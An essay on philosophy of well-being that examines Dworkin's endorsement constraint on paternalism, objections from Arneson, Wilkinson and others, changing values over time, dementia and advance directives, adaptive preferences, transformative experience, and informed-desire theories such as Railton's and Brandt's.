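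His example was people who want to ban homosexuality because they believe it is evil, not just less valuable than heterosexual relationships. Sládeček answers that this belief depends on particular religious or psychological attitudes and cannot justify a law to citizens who do not share them. He is right, and the example shows what a majority might do with the power to forbid evil ways of life. But this is a reason to deny majorities that power whether or not people benefit only from what they endorse.

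The constraint also leaves the state free to encourage what it thinks valuable. A council can build running paths or subsidize opera without overriding anyone's convictions. Sládeček points out that people often support public spending on things that play no part in their own lives. A taxpayer may want her city to preserve its old buildings and never visit one. These policies all rank some activities above others, which is what Kymlicka asked governments not to do. If Dworkin is right, the state cannot improve people's lives by forcing good things on them, but it can still offer those things and explain why they are good.

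### Samantha's poem and her love affair

The American philosopher Richard Arneson offers a case that comes closer to supporting the objection. In 1989 he held that a person's welfare is the satisfaction of her idealized preferences. He gave up this view partly because injustice can damage people so badly that they would still want very little after the calmest reflection. By the late 1990s he had adopted an objective list theory.

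Arneson imagines a woman, Samantha, who has written an excellent poem but denies that it has any value or improves her life, because she has picked up "a shallow and silly aesthetic theory" without examining it. On the constitutive view, the poem therefore doesn't benefit her at all. Arneson finds this unreasonable, because people often reject good things for confused reasons or for no reason at all. He agrees that Samantha would be better off if she valued the poem, which is what the additive view implies.

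One could object that the poem might be a fine achievement without being good for Samantha. Arneson replies by comparing two lives that differ only in that one contains excellent poetry. He thinks most people would judge that life to be better for the person living it, even if she dismissed the poetry. But it is hard to imagine the life with poetry without also imagining the hours of absorbed work. Nobody writes an excellent poem without repeatedly judging that one word is better than another. Dworkin could therefore say that Samantha endorsed what she was doing line by line, and that her silly theory is only what she says about it afterwards.

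Arneson also explains why the constraint seems plausible. People usually get little from things they see no value in, and it is easy to mistake this psychological fact for a truth about what value is. Someone who thinks the violin is pointless rarely practises enough to play well. A misanthrope who despises love is unlikely to let anyone know him well, so he misses most of what love offers. This explanation is a stronger objection than the poem, because it accounts for the misanthrope, Dworkin's best example, without the constraint.

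A defender could adopt a milder constraint, which requires only that a person have some positive attitude towards what benefits her, such as wanting it, even if she does not judge it valuable. (Hurka's weak version is different because it allows some value even to what a person doesn't endorse.) Arneson responds by changing the story so that Samantha deeply loves someone who loves her in return, but she has adopted a Stoic philosophy that says emotional attachment makes a life worse. She neither endorses the relationship nor wants it, and although she is contented enough, this is because of other things. The milder constraint implies that the relationship is worth nothing to her, which Arneson finds very hard to believe.

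But Samantha is supposed to love this person deeply. If she does, she is presumably glad when he comes home and worried when he is late, and these are positive attitudes even if she disapproves of them on philosophical grounds. If she feels nothing of the kind, it is not clear that she loves him. The case is a good objection to Dworkin's endorsement requirement, because love seems to benefit her without her endorsement. It doesn't show that a thing can benefit someone who has no positive attitude to it at all.

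Some philosophers accept a requirement of that more modest kind. Arneson quotes Parfit's suggestion that knowledge, love and the awareness of beauty have no value when they are "entirely devoid of pleasure", and that what is good for someone is to engage in such things while strongly wanting to. Parfit requires desire and enjoyment instead of the judgment Dworkin required, so he can say that Samantha benefits from love to the extent she enjoys it, whatever she thinks of attachment.

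Arneson rejects this as well. He holds that something can make a person's life better in itself even if she neither desires nor enjoys it. But an objective list may include some kinds of satisfaction, and it may require a minimum of satisfaction before a life counts as going well overall. That seems enough to explain why a joyless life is a poor one, even if the person achieves a lot. It does not settle whether love that a person neither wants nor enjoys adds anything to her life, and on that question Parfit's answer is at least as plausible as Arneson's.

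### Mistaken refusals

Wilkinson argues that, for some important kinds of mistake, Dworkin's constraint is either very hard to believe or too narrow to exclude as much paternalism as Dworkin wanted. Suppose a father sees no value in being close to his children because he once read that affection makes children weak. His wife insists that he spend his evenings with them, and they grow close. If the constraint implies that one false claim in a book can stop this closeness from improving his life at all, it is very hard to believe.

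Dworkin could instead ignore refusals that depend on factual mistakes, but then the constraint protects much less. Wilkinson draws on the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between basic judgments, which a person would hold whatever the facts were, and non-basic ones, which she might give up if the facts were different. The father's judgment is non-basic, and so are most judgments about how to live. A devout woman might refuse a secular career because she believes God has called her to something else. An official who thinks there is no God could class that belief as a factual mistake and ignore her refusal. Dworkin particularly wanted to protect religious convictions, and the narrower constraint might fail to protect them.

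The constraint also doesn't rule out making people do what they already endorse. Hurka describes a philosopher who thinks reading philosophy is better than watching television but is too weak-willed to turn the set off. His wife forces or tricks him into reading. He endorses the activity, so even on the constitutive view it can benefit him. Sládeček replies that the philosopher might accept this from his wife but not from the police. Most people would agree, but their reason would be that the police have no right to make him read, even if he would be better off reading.

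The philosopher Sarah Conly defends coercive paternalism when it helps people achieve goals they already have. Many laws that people call paternalistic do this. Dworkin did not object to seat belt laws, and his argument gives him no obvious reason to object to a ban on cigarettes if most smokers would rather not smoke. The constraint mainly protects against governments that try to replace people's ideals, for example by enforcing a state religion.

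According to Wilkinson, Dworkin's main argument for the constraint was based on integrity, which a person has when she lives by her own convictions. The argument seems to be that a life forced on Helen would not be true to her convictions. But in the ordinary sense of the word, other people cannot directly damage someone's integrity. If the police carry an atheist into church, he has not betrayed his atheism. He would damage his integrity if he went willingly to please his employer, even though no one forced him.

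Dworkin also discussed a Jehovah's Witness who asks for a blood transfusion when his life depends on it, even though his faith forbids it. Dworkin thought the man's right of autonomy meant that he should get it. But Wilkinson observes that the man is choosing against his own critical interests as he sees them. If integrity mattered most, that would be a reason to refuse him. Respecting what people choose and keeping them true to their convictions are different aims, and only the first gives much support to a general opposition to paternalism. Wilkinson adds that the constraint gives no sensible answer when people change their minds about the value of their lives.

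### Paternalism without the constraint

If endorsement is not necessary, a state could in principle improve Helen's life against her will. Arneson accepts this. He gives the example of Tom, a young man who wants to end his life because of a trivial disappointment, such as losing a job competition. Tom is not ill or misinformed, and he knows that he would get over it and live a normal life. Arneson thinks it is permissible for others to stop him, even though his choice is fully voluntary.

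Few people would disagree about Tom, but his case is a problem for the view that a voluntary choice about one's own life always settles the matter, not for Dworkin's view. Tom has no considered conviction that a normal life would be worthless, and he says he would soon be living one again without regret. A counterexample to the constraint would need someone who would never come to value what others had saved for him.

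Arneson also argues from fairness. Some people are much better than others at gathering information and sticking to a decision, partly because of their genes and upbringing. Bad choosers tend to have worse lives and to gain more from restrictions, so anyone who gives priority to the worse-off has a reason to favour some paternalism. He suspects that opposing it is "an ideology of the good choosers". The suspicion is fair when the mistakes are about money or health, but it applies less well to Helen, who was excellent at getting what she wanted.

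He still wants governments to be restrained. Laws are blunt and will restrict people who do not need restricting. Publicly marking some citizens as bad choosers humiliates them and weakens their confidence. Autonomy is also on his list of goods, and the autonomy a person loses through a restriction may outweigh what she gains in other goods.

*From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* argues that this last reason reintroduces endorsement. Arneson defines autonomy as pursuing and achieving goals a person has adopted for herself after reflective scrutiny, so he cannot value it without giving weight to what she endorses on reflection. The paper contrasts him with Joseph Raz, who defined autonomy by a person's mental abilities, range of options and independence, and so could value it without asking whether she endorses any particular goal.

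The paper is right about the definition, but this doesn't commit Arneson to the constraint. Suppose that the guardian's interference lowers the value of Helen's life by 3 because she loses autonomy. If the forced life would otherwise be worth 10, it is worth 7, which is still more than the 4 she would get from status. If it would otherwise be worth only 6, the loss of autonomy reduces it to 3, and she would be better off left alone. Autonomy therefore gives her some protection on Arneson's view, but a large enough gain can outweigh it. Dworkin's view rules this out because it holds that the forced life would bring her no gain. Arneson's list will therefore disappoint anyone who wants a firm limit to paternalism, and this is the stronger part of the paper's complaint.

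### Rational rejection

The paper's own proposal, conditional objectivism, replaces the demand for endorsement with a weaker condition. Something on the objective list benefits a person unless she would rationally reject it on reflection. Friendship can therefore benefit someone who values it but is too lazy to see her friends, someone who is indifferent to it, and someone who rejects it out of ignorance or prejudice. Only a person who understands what friendship offers and sincerely concludes that it has no value for her does not benefit from it.

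In the earlier notation, the benefit is 0 if she would rationally reject the thing and *v* otherwise. Theories of idealized preference use a person's improved judgment to determine what is good for her in the first place. Here the list does that, and her judgment can only remove things from it.

The paper tries to show that the condition makes a practical difference by imagining a state that penalizes people for not living in nuclear families, on the ground that close relationships are an objective good. But someone may reject the nuclear family after careful thought without rejecting close relationships, and an objectivist like Arneson could agree that there are many good ways to have them. To distinguish the two theories, the example would need someone who rejects close relationships of every kind.

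Samantha's case is a better test. Her rejection of the poem is easy to classify because she adopted a bad theory without thinking about it. The poem therefore benefits her, as Arneson said, despite her poor reason for rejecting it.

The Stoic Samantha is a harder case. The paper says that she too rejects her relationship irrationally, because her philosophical belief is mistaken. But it also says that the test of rationality is procedural, so a rejection passes if it is informed, clear-headed and free of distortion, even if the reasons for it are incorrect. Suppose Samantha has read the Stoics and their critics for ten years, knows well what it is like to love someone, and still concludes that attachment makes her life worse. She passes that test. Conditional objectivism then implies that love does not benefit her, which is the verdict Arneson found so implausible.

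The paper could keep its verdict by saying that no rational person could accept Stoicism, but this would require a view about which values are correct, which the procedural test was meant to avoid. It would do better to accept that love doesn't benefit a fully reflective Stoic. This is still hard to believe if she loves deeply, but far fewer people would be in her position than in that of Dworkin's misanthrope, who only has to think that love is worthless.

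The same difficulty arises with the people who led Arneson to give up his earlier view. The paper lists adaptive preferences among the distortions that make a rejection irrational. But Arneson was worried about people so damaged that they would still want very little even if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. If such a person calmly rejects an education, her rejection passes the procedural test, so by that test education is no longer a good for her.

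Conditional objectivism also gives little protection to people who have not thought about the matter. At forty, Helen has never asked herself whether friendship matters. She has no considered objection to it, and her conclusions at fifty suggest that thinking harder would not have given her one. On this view, then, the dinners in her guardian's diary would make her life better even if she spent them wanting to be back at the office.

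## Endorsement that changes over time or was shaped by pressure

Suppose the guardian's dinners change Helen's mind. By fifty she loves her friends, thinks little of professional rank and is grateful to the guardian she resented at forty. On Dworkin's constraint, the friendships benefit her in themselves only if she endorses them, but she rejected them for years. Does her endorsement now mean that she benefited from the evenings she spent wishing she were at the office? And if her promotions did her some good while she was proud of them, does her contempt for them now cancel that good?

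### When the endorsement has to come

One answer is that a thing benefits a person only while she endorses it. Suppose a man nurses his dying father for a year. He thinks of it as drudgery that any paid carer could do, and he wants his old life back. Ten years later he thinks that nothing else he has done mattered as much. This answer implies that the year in itself added nothing to his life, and that he is wrong to think it did. Dworkin held a less strict view, accepting that a child whose parents make him practise an instrument may benefit if he later agrees that it made his life better.

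If later judgments count, the last one has the advantage of drawing on the most experience, but a person's judgment can also get worse over time. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, observed that many poets "make worse and worse selections" in successive editions of their *Selected Poems*. Suppose a poet of eighty drops the poems that made her name and keeps weaker ones. If her last judgment settled what was good for her, writing the great poems would have added nothing to her life, even though she was proud of them for fifty years and changed her mind only because her taste had declined.

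A person's later judgment of a choice can also depend on which option they chose. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) imagines Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel she has had in mind for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards above the level of the book, so she would wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, know that the book would have met them, and wish she had written it. She will regret her choice either way, so she can't use her later verdict to work out which life is better for her.

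We could instead go by the view a person held longest. Dorf on Law's *Justice O'Connor and our Future Selves* (2018) discusses Jill, who would be happier in a new relationship but would have to go against the person she used to be. A colleague asked why anyone should "hold Jill hostage to her former self" if she is competent to consent. The post's tentative answer is that she can consent to the relationship but is not competent to reject who she has been for most of her life.

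Parfit's Venice example makes this hard to accept as a general rule. A man spends fifty years working to save Venice and paying into a fund for its preservation. Then he develops a new passion and stops caring about the city. He has only a few years left, so no new desire can match his old ones in strength and duration combined. If strength and duration both count, he would make his life worse by cancelling the payments, even though he doesn't want to make them and never will again. Parfit was criticizing a theory about desires, but counting years of endorsement has the same problem. If Helen valued status from twenty-five to fifty and dies at seventy, she will have endorsed friendship for only twenty years, against twenty-five for status, so her change of mind will have come too late to outweigh her earlier view.

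The remaining option is to trust the judgment she made when her mind worked best. This handles the case of the old poet, but people can think clearly and still be wrong about what to live for. Helen, for example, was probably sharper at forty than she will ever be again. Hawkins (2014) argues more generally in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* that someone can reflect carefully on her values, live up to them, and then judge that she is no better off.

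Wilkinson concludes that no interpretation of the endorsement constraint gives sensible results for people who change their minds about the value of their lives. If endorsement at any time were enough, a month of teenage enthusiasm would satisfy the constraint. If endorsement had to be constant, one winter of doubt could mean that a vocation added nothing to the value of a person's life.

Each rule seems wrong when it favours what looks like the worse judgment. We side with Helen at fifty because we think she has noticed something, and against the poet at eighty because we think she has stopped noticing things. Parfit similarly thought it plausible that a person can rationally ignore a desire she lost by changing her mind about what is worth wanting, unless she regards the change as a corruption. But a defender of the constraint can't simply say that the better judgment counts, because he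 would need to know what is good for Helen before he could tell which of her endorsements to respect. The constraint was supposed to protect her from people who think they know what is good for her.

He might do better to say that status benefited Helen while she valued it and friendship benefits her now, rather than look for a single verdict. This seems fine for a good like an evening's company, but it is less satisfactory for critical interests, which on Dworkin's account concern what makes a whole life good. Helen at fifty wants to know whether she wasted twenty-five years, and saying that status benefited her at the time doesn't answer her question.

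### Dementia and the earlier self

Doctors sometimes have to decide which of a patient's judgments to follow. They normally defer to patients who can make their own decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, someone who expects to lose that ability can leave instructions, called an advance directive. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day and seemed to read her mystery novel in no particular order. The medical student who met her thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asked what doctors should do if Margo, while she was well, had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia.

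Dworkin thought that refusing treatment would be best for Margo, as well as what she had asked for. On Hawkins's account of his reasoning, the directive expresses a critical interest because it rests on Margo's judgment about what would make her life good. Dworkin assumed that at her stage of the disease she has only experiential interests, in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. He held that critical interests matter more to how well a life goes, and that satisfying them can benefit a person who will never feel satisfied. In his view, Margo's present enjoyment therefore counts for something, but her earlier conviction outweighs it.

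Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, argues that people with dementia can still form critical interests. Dworkin thought that critical interests depend on a sense of one's life as a whole, which Alzheimer's destroys. Jaworska replies that people can value something without that sense, for instance if they think it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, or if their self-respect depends on it. One patient she discusses dismissed the games at his day centre as filler but was proud to be helping a scientist with research.

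If Jaworska is right, Dworkin's position is difficult to keep consistent. He forbids Helen's guardian to override her convictions at forty, whatever she may think later, but he lets Margo's old convictions override what she wants now. He could explain the difference by saying that Margo no longer has convictions, but that explanation doesn't apply to a patient who still values things. *Remaining True to Ourselves* describes a related view, on which the capacity to value or care gives a person's present perspective a standing of its own.

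But Jaworska's reply still leaves a conflict between an old value and a new one, and Hawkins points out that someone could insist the old one wins. Hawkins thinks past desires never help determine what is good for a person. In her example, Rupina knew that some people with dementia are happy, but signed a directive because she disliked the thought of her life ending that way. Now she has dementia, enjoys most of her days and has told her caregivers that she is afraid of dying. If she catches pneumonia, Hawkins thinks antibiotics would be best for her, even though doctors might have to withhold them out of respect for her earlier decision.

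Hawkins limits this conclusion to patients like Rupina, since many people with Alzheimer's are frightened or distressed much of the time. She seems right about Rupina, and the case is strong evidence against the idea that a person's most competent judgment always determines what is good for her. The claim that past desires never matter goes further. Parfit considered a man who works all his life to save Venice, which a flood destroys after his death. He thought one could defensibly either claim or deny that the man's life went less well than people had believed. If the claim is right, a desire the man no longer has can affect how well his life went, but that still wouldn't make it good for Rupina to die of pneumonia.

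### Gratitude that coercion produces

Helen's thanks to her guardian raise a different doubt, because the guardian helped to produce them. Dworkin required endorsement to be genuine, and he thought it wasn't if someone was hypnotized, brainwashed or frightened into it. He argued that a threat of punishment weakens a person's ability to judge the change on its merits. So if a state threatens atheists with prison and one of them is devout and grateful ten years later, his gratitude doesn't show that the threat improved his life, even if it is sincere.

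Dworkin allowed the music lessons because they are brief and limited, and a child who never comes to like music has lost little. Those reasons concern the harm done if the lessons fail, and leave open whether the child's later approval is genuine if they succeed. Fear of a strict piano teacher may have shaped that approval.

George Sher thought that an endorsement can become a person's own even if pressure first produced it. According to Wilkinson, Sher's condition is that the endorsement be responsive to reasons. A convert meets it if he has read his faith's critics, can say what attracts him to the faith and would leave if he found good enough reason to. If objections frighten him, the threat is presumably still influencing him. Wayne Sumner also held that people can come to endorse something authentically after indoctrination.

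I think it's hard to reject this reply without rejecting most people's values, since nobody chooses their early childhood influences. Helen's respect for rank came partly from her mother, the judge. The rabbi's daughter kept the Sabbath before she could ask why. If bad or unchosen origins permanently invalidated an endorsement, neither woman could ever make her values her own by examining them.

But the reply creates a problem for Dworkin. If the convert's faith has become authentic and religious devotion is valuable, the threat of prison led to a benefit that the constraint allows. Liberals who want to condemn the threat then have to say that the state had no right to make it, or point to the people who went to prison or spent their lives pretending to believe.

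Gratitude can be authentic without showing that an intervention was a good idea. Pettigrew imagines Deborah, who has decided to have a baby but is carrying a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months, the risk will be gone. She would probably love a child conceived now so much that she would not exchange it for the healthy child she could have had by waiting. Her gladness would be authentic, but it gives her no reason to conceive now.

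L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein have a similar worry about nudges, which steer people towards an option without forbidding the others. One way to test a nudge is to ask whether people approve of it afterwards. As Pettigrew explains their objection to this test, if the nudge leads someone into an experience that changes her values, she may approve of the nudge only because her values changed. Helen's approval of her guardian has the same problem. At fifty she can sincerely say that she values her friends, but she might have been just as grateful to a guardian who had worn her down into valuing embroidery.

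### Wants that shrink to fit

Poverty and lack of opportunity can also shape what people endorse, without anyone intending it. The philosopher Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. The fox's wants adjust without his noticing, and he then believes that he never cared for grapes. Elster called this adaptive preference formation and distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to want what one can get, as the Stoics recommended.

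The economist Amartya Sen saw how much injustice such adjustment can hide. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* quotes a passage about a landless labourer who thinks only about his next meal, a servant who wants a few hours' rest and a housewife who hopes for "a little individuality". They may all have learned to want no more than their circumstances allow. If we measure their well-being by how far they get what they want, a small concession will make their lives look much better than they are. Asking what they endorse instead may not help, since the housewife may sincerely believe that a good wife should have no ambitions.

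Better information and time to think may help people where oppression mainly stops them from thinking clearly. A girl who has never heard of a woman doctor may want to be a doctor as soon as she meets one. But information and time would not help the people whose case led Arneson to give up idealized preferences, because they would still want very little however calmly they reflected.

Kymlicka's account of how people question their values suggests why. The rabbi's daughter can judge the Sabbath only by the other things she cares about. If the housewife does the same, she will judge her lack of ambition by her ideals of modesty and service, which she learned in the same house from the same people. The more thoroughly poverty or subordination has shaped someone's outlook, the less likely she is to find a reason within it to question what she values.

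But not every preference that people have adapted to their circumstances is suspect. A runner who loses the use of her legs may take up the cello and come to care about it more than she ever cared about running. There seems to be nothing wrong with her love of music, even though she would never have tried the cello if she could still run. If she would go back to running given the chance, that would show only that running is also worth doing. The housewife's case differs because she seems to have lost interest in things that are still good for her. We can't say this from the history of her preferences alone, because it also depends on a view of what is good for people. That is uncomfortable for liberals, who have good reason to be wary of officials who decide that a contented woman has an adaptive preference.

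### Values one cannot judge in advance

Reflection can also fail someone whose circumstances have been fair. L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences change what people value and teach them what something is like, which they could not have known beforehand. Her best-known example is having a child. A childless person cannot judge how much she would like parenthood by imagining it, because as a parent she would have different priorities. Paul suggested that she could instead choose by asking whether she wants to discover who she would become.

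Pettigrew had been trying for more than a decade to decide whether to adopt. He knew he would have less time for his friends, which he minded. But he had watched friends become parents and start to value time with their children above time with him, without liking him any less. Such observations are useful evidence about whether he would be happy as a parent, but he can't learn from them whether his new priorities would be an improvement.

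Agnes Callard argued in *Aspiration* (2018) that people often acquire values gradually and partly by their own efforts, so they can change their values without choosing blindly. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music, though she can't yet hear what is good about it. She may have to promise herself chocolate to stay awake through a symphony. She knows chocolate is a poor reason to listen and hopes to replace it with a better one. Callard calls such reasons proleptic, meaning that the person acts on them in anticipation of a value she does not yet fully grasp.

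Pettigrew's example of Giang fits this description. Giang values seriousness and thinks joking with friends is a waste of time, but he would like to value frivolity a little more. He could do so by spending more time with his friend Gail, who seems to him to strike the right balance. It is unclear how Dworkin's constraint applies to Giang, because he doesn't yet endorse frivolity but does endorse becoming someone who would. He is also much better placed than Helen under her guardian, because he chose the change himself and can stop seeing Gail if he doesn't like how he is changing.

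Aspiration can still go wrong. A young man can aspire to be the sort of person who cares about wine, work at it for years, and end up a snob. Learning to see a value may feel much the same as talking yourself into one, at least at first.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew proposes a method for people who foresee a change in their values but can't tell whether to welcome it. He suggests that they treat themselves as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. To decide, a person assigns a number to how much each self values each outcome, weights the selves and takes the average.

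His main example is Aneri, who has offers from the police and from her local council, where she would be a conservation officer. She slightly prefers conformity to self-direction. The council job would suit her as she is, while police work would leave her too little freedom. But she expects that police training would make her value conformity more, and that she would then like being an officer. Pettigrew gives police work a value of 3 for her present self and 10 for the self she would become. Conservation gets 5 from her present self and 5 from her future self, since that job would not change her values. If she ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of *w*, the results are:

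- Police: 3*w* + 10(1 − *w*)
- Conservation: 5*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5

| Weight on present self | Police | Conservation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 4.4 | 5 |

She should join the police if *w* is below 5/7 (about 0.71) and the council if it is above. Pettigrew doesn't claim that everyone should use the same weights, and much of his book is about how to set them.

The method requires a common scale for the values of different selves. Pettigrew compares working without one to averaging Celsius temperatures with Fahrenheit ones. If the future officer's enthusiasm deserved a 6 instead of a 10, police work would score 4.5 with equal weights, and Aneri should choose conservation. It is hard to say what would make either number correct, since she can't feel both degrees of enthusiasm and compare them.

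The advice can also depend on how finely one describes the options. In another of Pettigrew's examples, adopting a child called Sophie scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If the calculation treats Sophie being an introvert and Sophie being an extrovert as separate possibilities, and the parent's values shift with the evidence about which she is, adopting scores 0. Pettigrew responds that the description should be detailed enough to include everything that any of the person's selves would care about. This gives a definite answer in principle, though few people could list what all their possible selves would care about.

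A more basic objection is that the method treats values as if they were tastes. Parfit discussed Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values spontaneity, risk and strong emotions, and expects in twenty years to value security, status and wealth. Parfit thought it "clearly irrational" for the young man to give those later values the same weight as his present ones if he thinks the later ones are worthless. Pettigrew's weights need not be equal, but any positive weight lets values the young man believes to be mistaken count in his decision.

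The young man might reply that he is fallible and that his older self could be right. Parfit took this seriously but thought it gave the young man no special reason to defer to his own future values. If he should give weight to them because he might be wrong, he should give as much weight to the values of anyone else who is equally likely to be right. And if he believes he will have grown wiser, and knows what he will think, he has in effect already changed his mind.

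So it matters why Aneri's values would change. If she expected to learn something about conformity from police work that she has missed, she would have a reason to trust her future self's judgment. But she expects only to absorb the outlook of the people around her, as most of us do at work. She therefore has good reason to think she would be content in the police, but this gives her no reason to think conformity is worth more than she now believes.

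## Defining a person's good by what she would want if better informed

Under Pettigrew's method, Aneri weighs the values she has and the values she expects to have, without considering whether either set rests on a good understanding of police work. According to informed-desire theories, a person's good depends instead on what she would want if she understood her options properly, so the self whose desires determine her good may never exist.

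Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) traces the approach to Mill, who proposed to settle which of two pleasures is better by asking people fully acquainted with both. A person can want something that would be bad for her, or not want something that would be good for her. A woman may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart when the two are incompatible, and someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want any, even though she would love it. In both cases it seems natural to go by what the person would want if she were better informed.

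As in other desire theories, what is good for a person depends on desire. The marriage is bad for the woman because she wouldn't want it if she knew what it would be like. She can therefore be mistaken about her own good even if nothing has value apart from people's attitudes.

### What to improve and whom to ask

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick suggested that if we define a person's good by her desires, we should use the ones she would have with "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting each thing would be like. Her good still depends on what she herself would want. At thirty, Helen may have pictured the announcement that she had made partner but not an ordinary working day fifteen years later. If a full forecast would have stopped her wanting the partnership, her desire was a mistake, and we can say so without claiming that status is worthless in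 itself.

In 1979 the American philosopher Richard Brandt turned the forecast of what a person would want if better informed into a kind of treatment, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly recalls the relevant facts, as vividly as she can, at moments when they bear on what she wants. Brandt thought that people acquire many desires by conditioning and that this exercise can weaken them. He counted a desire as rational if it survived. Suppose Helen wants a promotion because her mother only ever praised her for winning school prizes. Before each application she reminds herself that her mother no longer follows her career. If the desire fades, it was irrational by Brandt's test.

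The test could rule out some desires that seem reasonable, such as a liking for Christmas carols or affection for one's mother, since people acquire these by association too. Brandt replied that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated reminders of the facts would actually weaken it. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper objects that this is no different from asking whether the desire conceivably might fade, because nobody has carried out the repetition in either case. But what would happen is different from what conceivably might, even if nobody tries it. A more serious problem is that the test measures how persistent a desire is, so a phobia might pass it while a new love fails.

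Sidgwick and Brandt both ask what the improved person would want for herself, but that may not suit the person she is now. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose informed self has studied mathematics and loves proving theorems. The informed self's love of theorems hardly shows that the labourer would be better off with a difficult one to prove.

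Peter Railton avoided this problem by asking the improved person for advice. In a 1986 essay, reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (Railton 2003), he imagined giving a man complete knowledge of his own constitution and circumstances, unlimited powers of imagination and faultless reasoning about how to achieve his ends. He then asked what this improved man would want his ordinary self to want, if he were to find himself in his ordinary self's position.

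Railton's example is Lonnie, a homesick traveller with an upset stomach who craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, his improved self, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. Railton thought that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and situation, not because Lonnie-Plus wants Lonnie to want them. Lonnie-Plus would form his wish by considering those facts. This brings Railton closer than Sidgwick or Brandt to the objective list, although the facts include what Lonnie likes and could learn to like.

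Lonnie can also correct his wants without an adviser. He drinks the milk and feels worse, then buys some 7-Up because the sign reminds him of home, and feels better. After a few more trips he wants clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, though he may never have heard of dehydration. Railton therefore expected people usually to be better judges of their own interests than others are, which supports Mill's distrust of guardians. But he thought this kind of learning was unreliable when the bad effects of a want are indirect, and he accepted that people often live their whole lives without recognizing some of their most fundamental interests. Helen enjoyed each promotion at once but took decades to notice what she had lost by neglecting her friends.

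David Lewis's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) defines values more generally, as whatever we would tend to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, valuing something means wanting to want it, so a smoker who wishes he had no craving for cigarettes does not value them. Conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully as possible, which doesn't require knowing every fact about it. Because Lewis asks what "we" would value, his definition concerns what is valuable for people of a certain kind rather than what is good for one of them. On this view, Helen at forty could be wrong about friendship because she had never seriously imagined a life built around it.

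### The man who counts grass

Rawls imagined an intelligent man who supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee, but who enjoys only counting blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. Rawls accepted that counting grass is this man's good. He suggested that the man might be neurotic and have taken up counting to avoid other people. But if the man can enjoy nothing else, and there is no feasible way to change him, a rational plan for his life will centre on counting grass.

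Full information would not necessarily stop the man from wanting to count grass. Bruckner (2016), in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, describes the opposing thought that he would surely lose interest if he really understood his abilities, his alternatives and how little there is to be said for counting grass. But he has been counting for years, so he can already predict very well what counting the next lawn will be like. Brandt's reminders might help if he is afraid of people, since he could learn that most of them are harmless, but they would do nothing if he simply likes counting. Railton's adviser, knowing that the man enjoys nothing else, would probably want him to go on wanting to count grass. Lewis could say that the rest of us would not value counting grass, but that doesn't settle what is good for someone so unlike us.

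In his part of the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (1998), James Griffin thinks it unlikely that satisfying this obsession with counting grass improves the man's life, except by sparing him the anxiety of not satisfying it. A person can keep a crazy aim however well he knows the facts and however logically he reasons. Griffin therefore considers a stricter standard, which counts a desire as informed only if it is formed in proper appreciation of the nature of its object. This would exclude the grass counter's desire if there is nothing in counting grass to appreciate. But the nature of the object then matters much more and the desire much less, and Griffin moves on to the view that well-being consists in having the things on a list.

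An informed-desire theorist can instead accept Rawls's verdict, which is less absurd than it sounds. The theory ranks the options open to one man, so it implies that he is better off counting grass than doing anything else he could do, but not that his life goes as well as other people's. We can think his life is sad and still believe it would be sadder without his lawns. The verdict is harder to accept in Parfit's version of the case, in which the man could make great progress in applied mathematics. That life looks much better, but according to the theory it is better for him only if he would want it if he were better informed.

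Bruckner thinks a strange desire can count towards a person's well-being without passing a test of full information. The person only has to be able to explain, if asked, what appeals to her about the thing she wants, in a way that others can understand. Someone who likes to watch the sunset might mention the colours. If all she can say is that she was brought up to do it, Bruckner concludes that watching it does not add to her well-being. By this standard, counting grass is good for the man if he can say, for instance, that he finds it peaceful and likes getting an exact answer.

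The philosopher Sharon Street similarly argues that our intuitions about eccentrics in general are worthless unless we imagine these people in detail. She is right that the case becomes less disturbing once we do. But Bruckner's condition seems too demanding. Margo, the woman with Alzheimer's disease, might have been unable to say what she saw in painting the same picture every day, but painting it still seems to have been good for her.

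### Whether anyone could know enough

The informed Helen has to compare the lives open to her, and if Paul is right about experiences such as parenthood, she can learn some of what she needs to know only by living them. Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that this makes the whole approach unworkable. If she lived the lives one after another and remembered them all, the earlier ones would change her experience of the later ones. Sobel's example is a first kiss. A person who has already tried many possible first kisses can't find out what another would be like for someone who has never kissed anyone.

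She might instead forget each life before she starts the next. But Helen may judge by a partner's standards just after living as a senior partner, and by a teacher's just after living as a village schoolteacher. If she then recovers all her memories, she has two conflicting verdicts and needs a further standard to decide between them.

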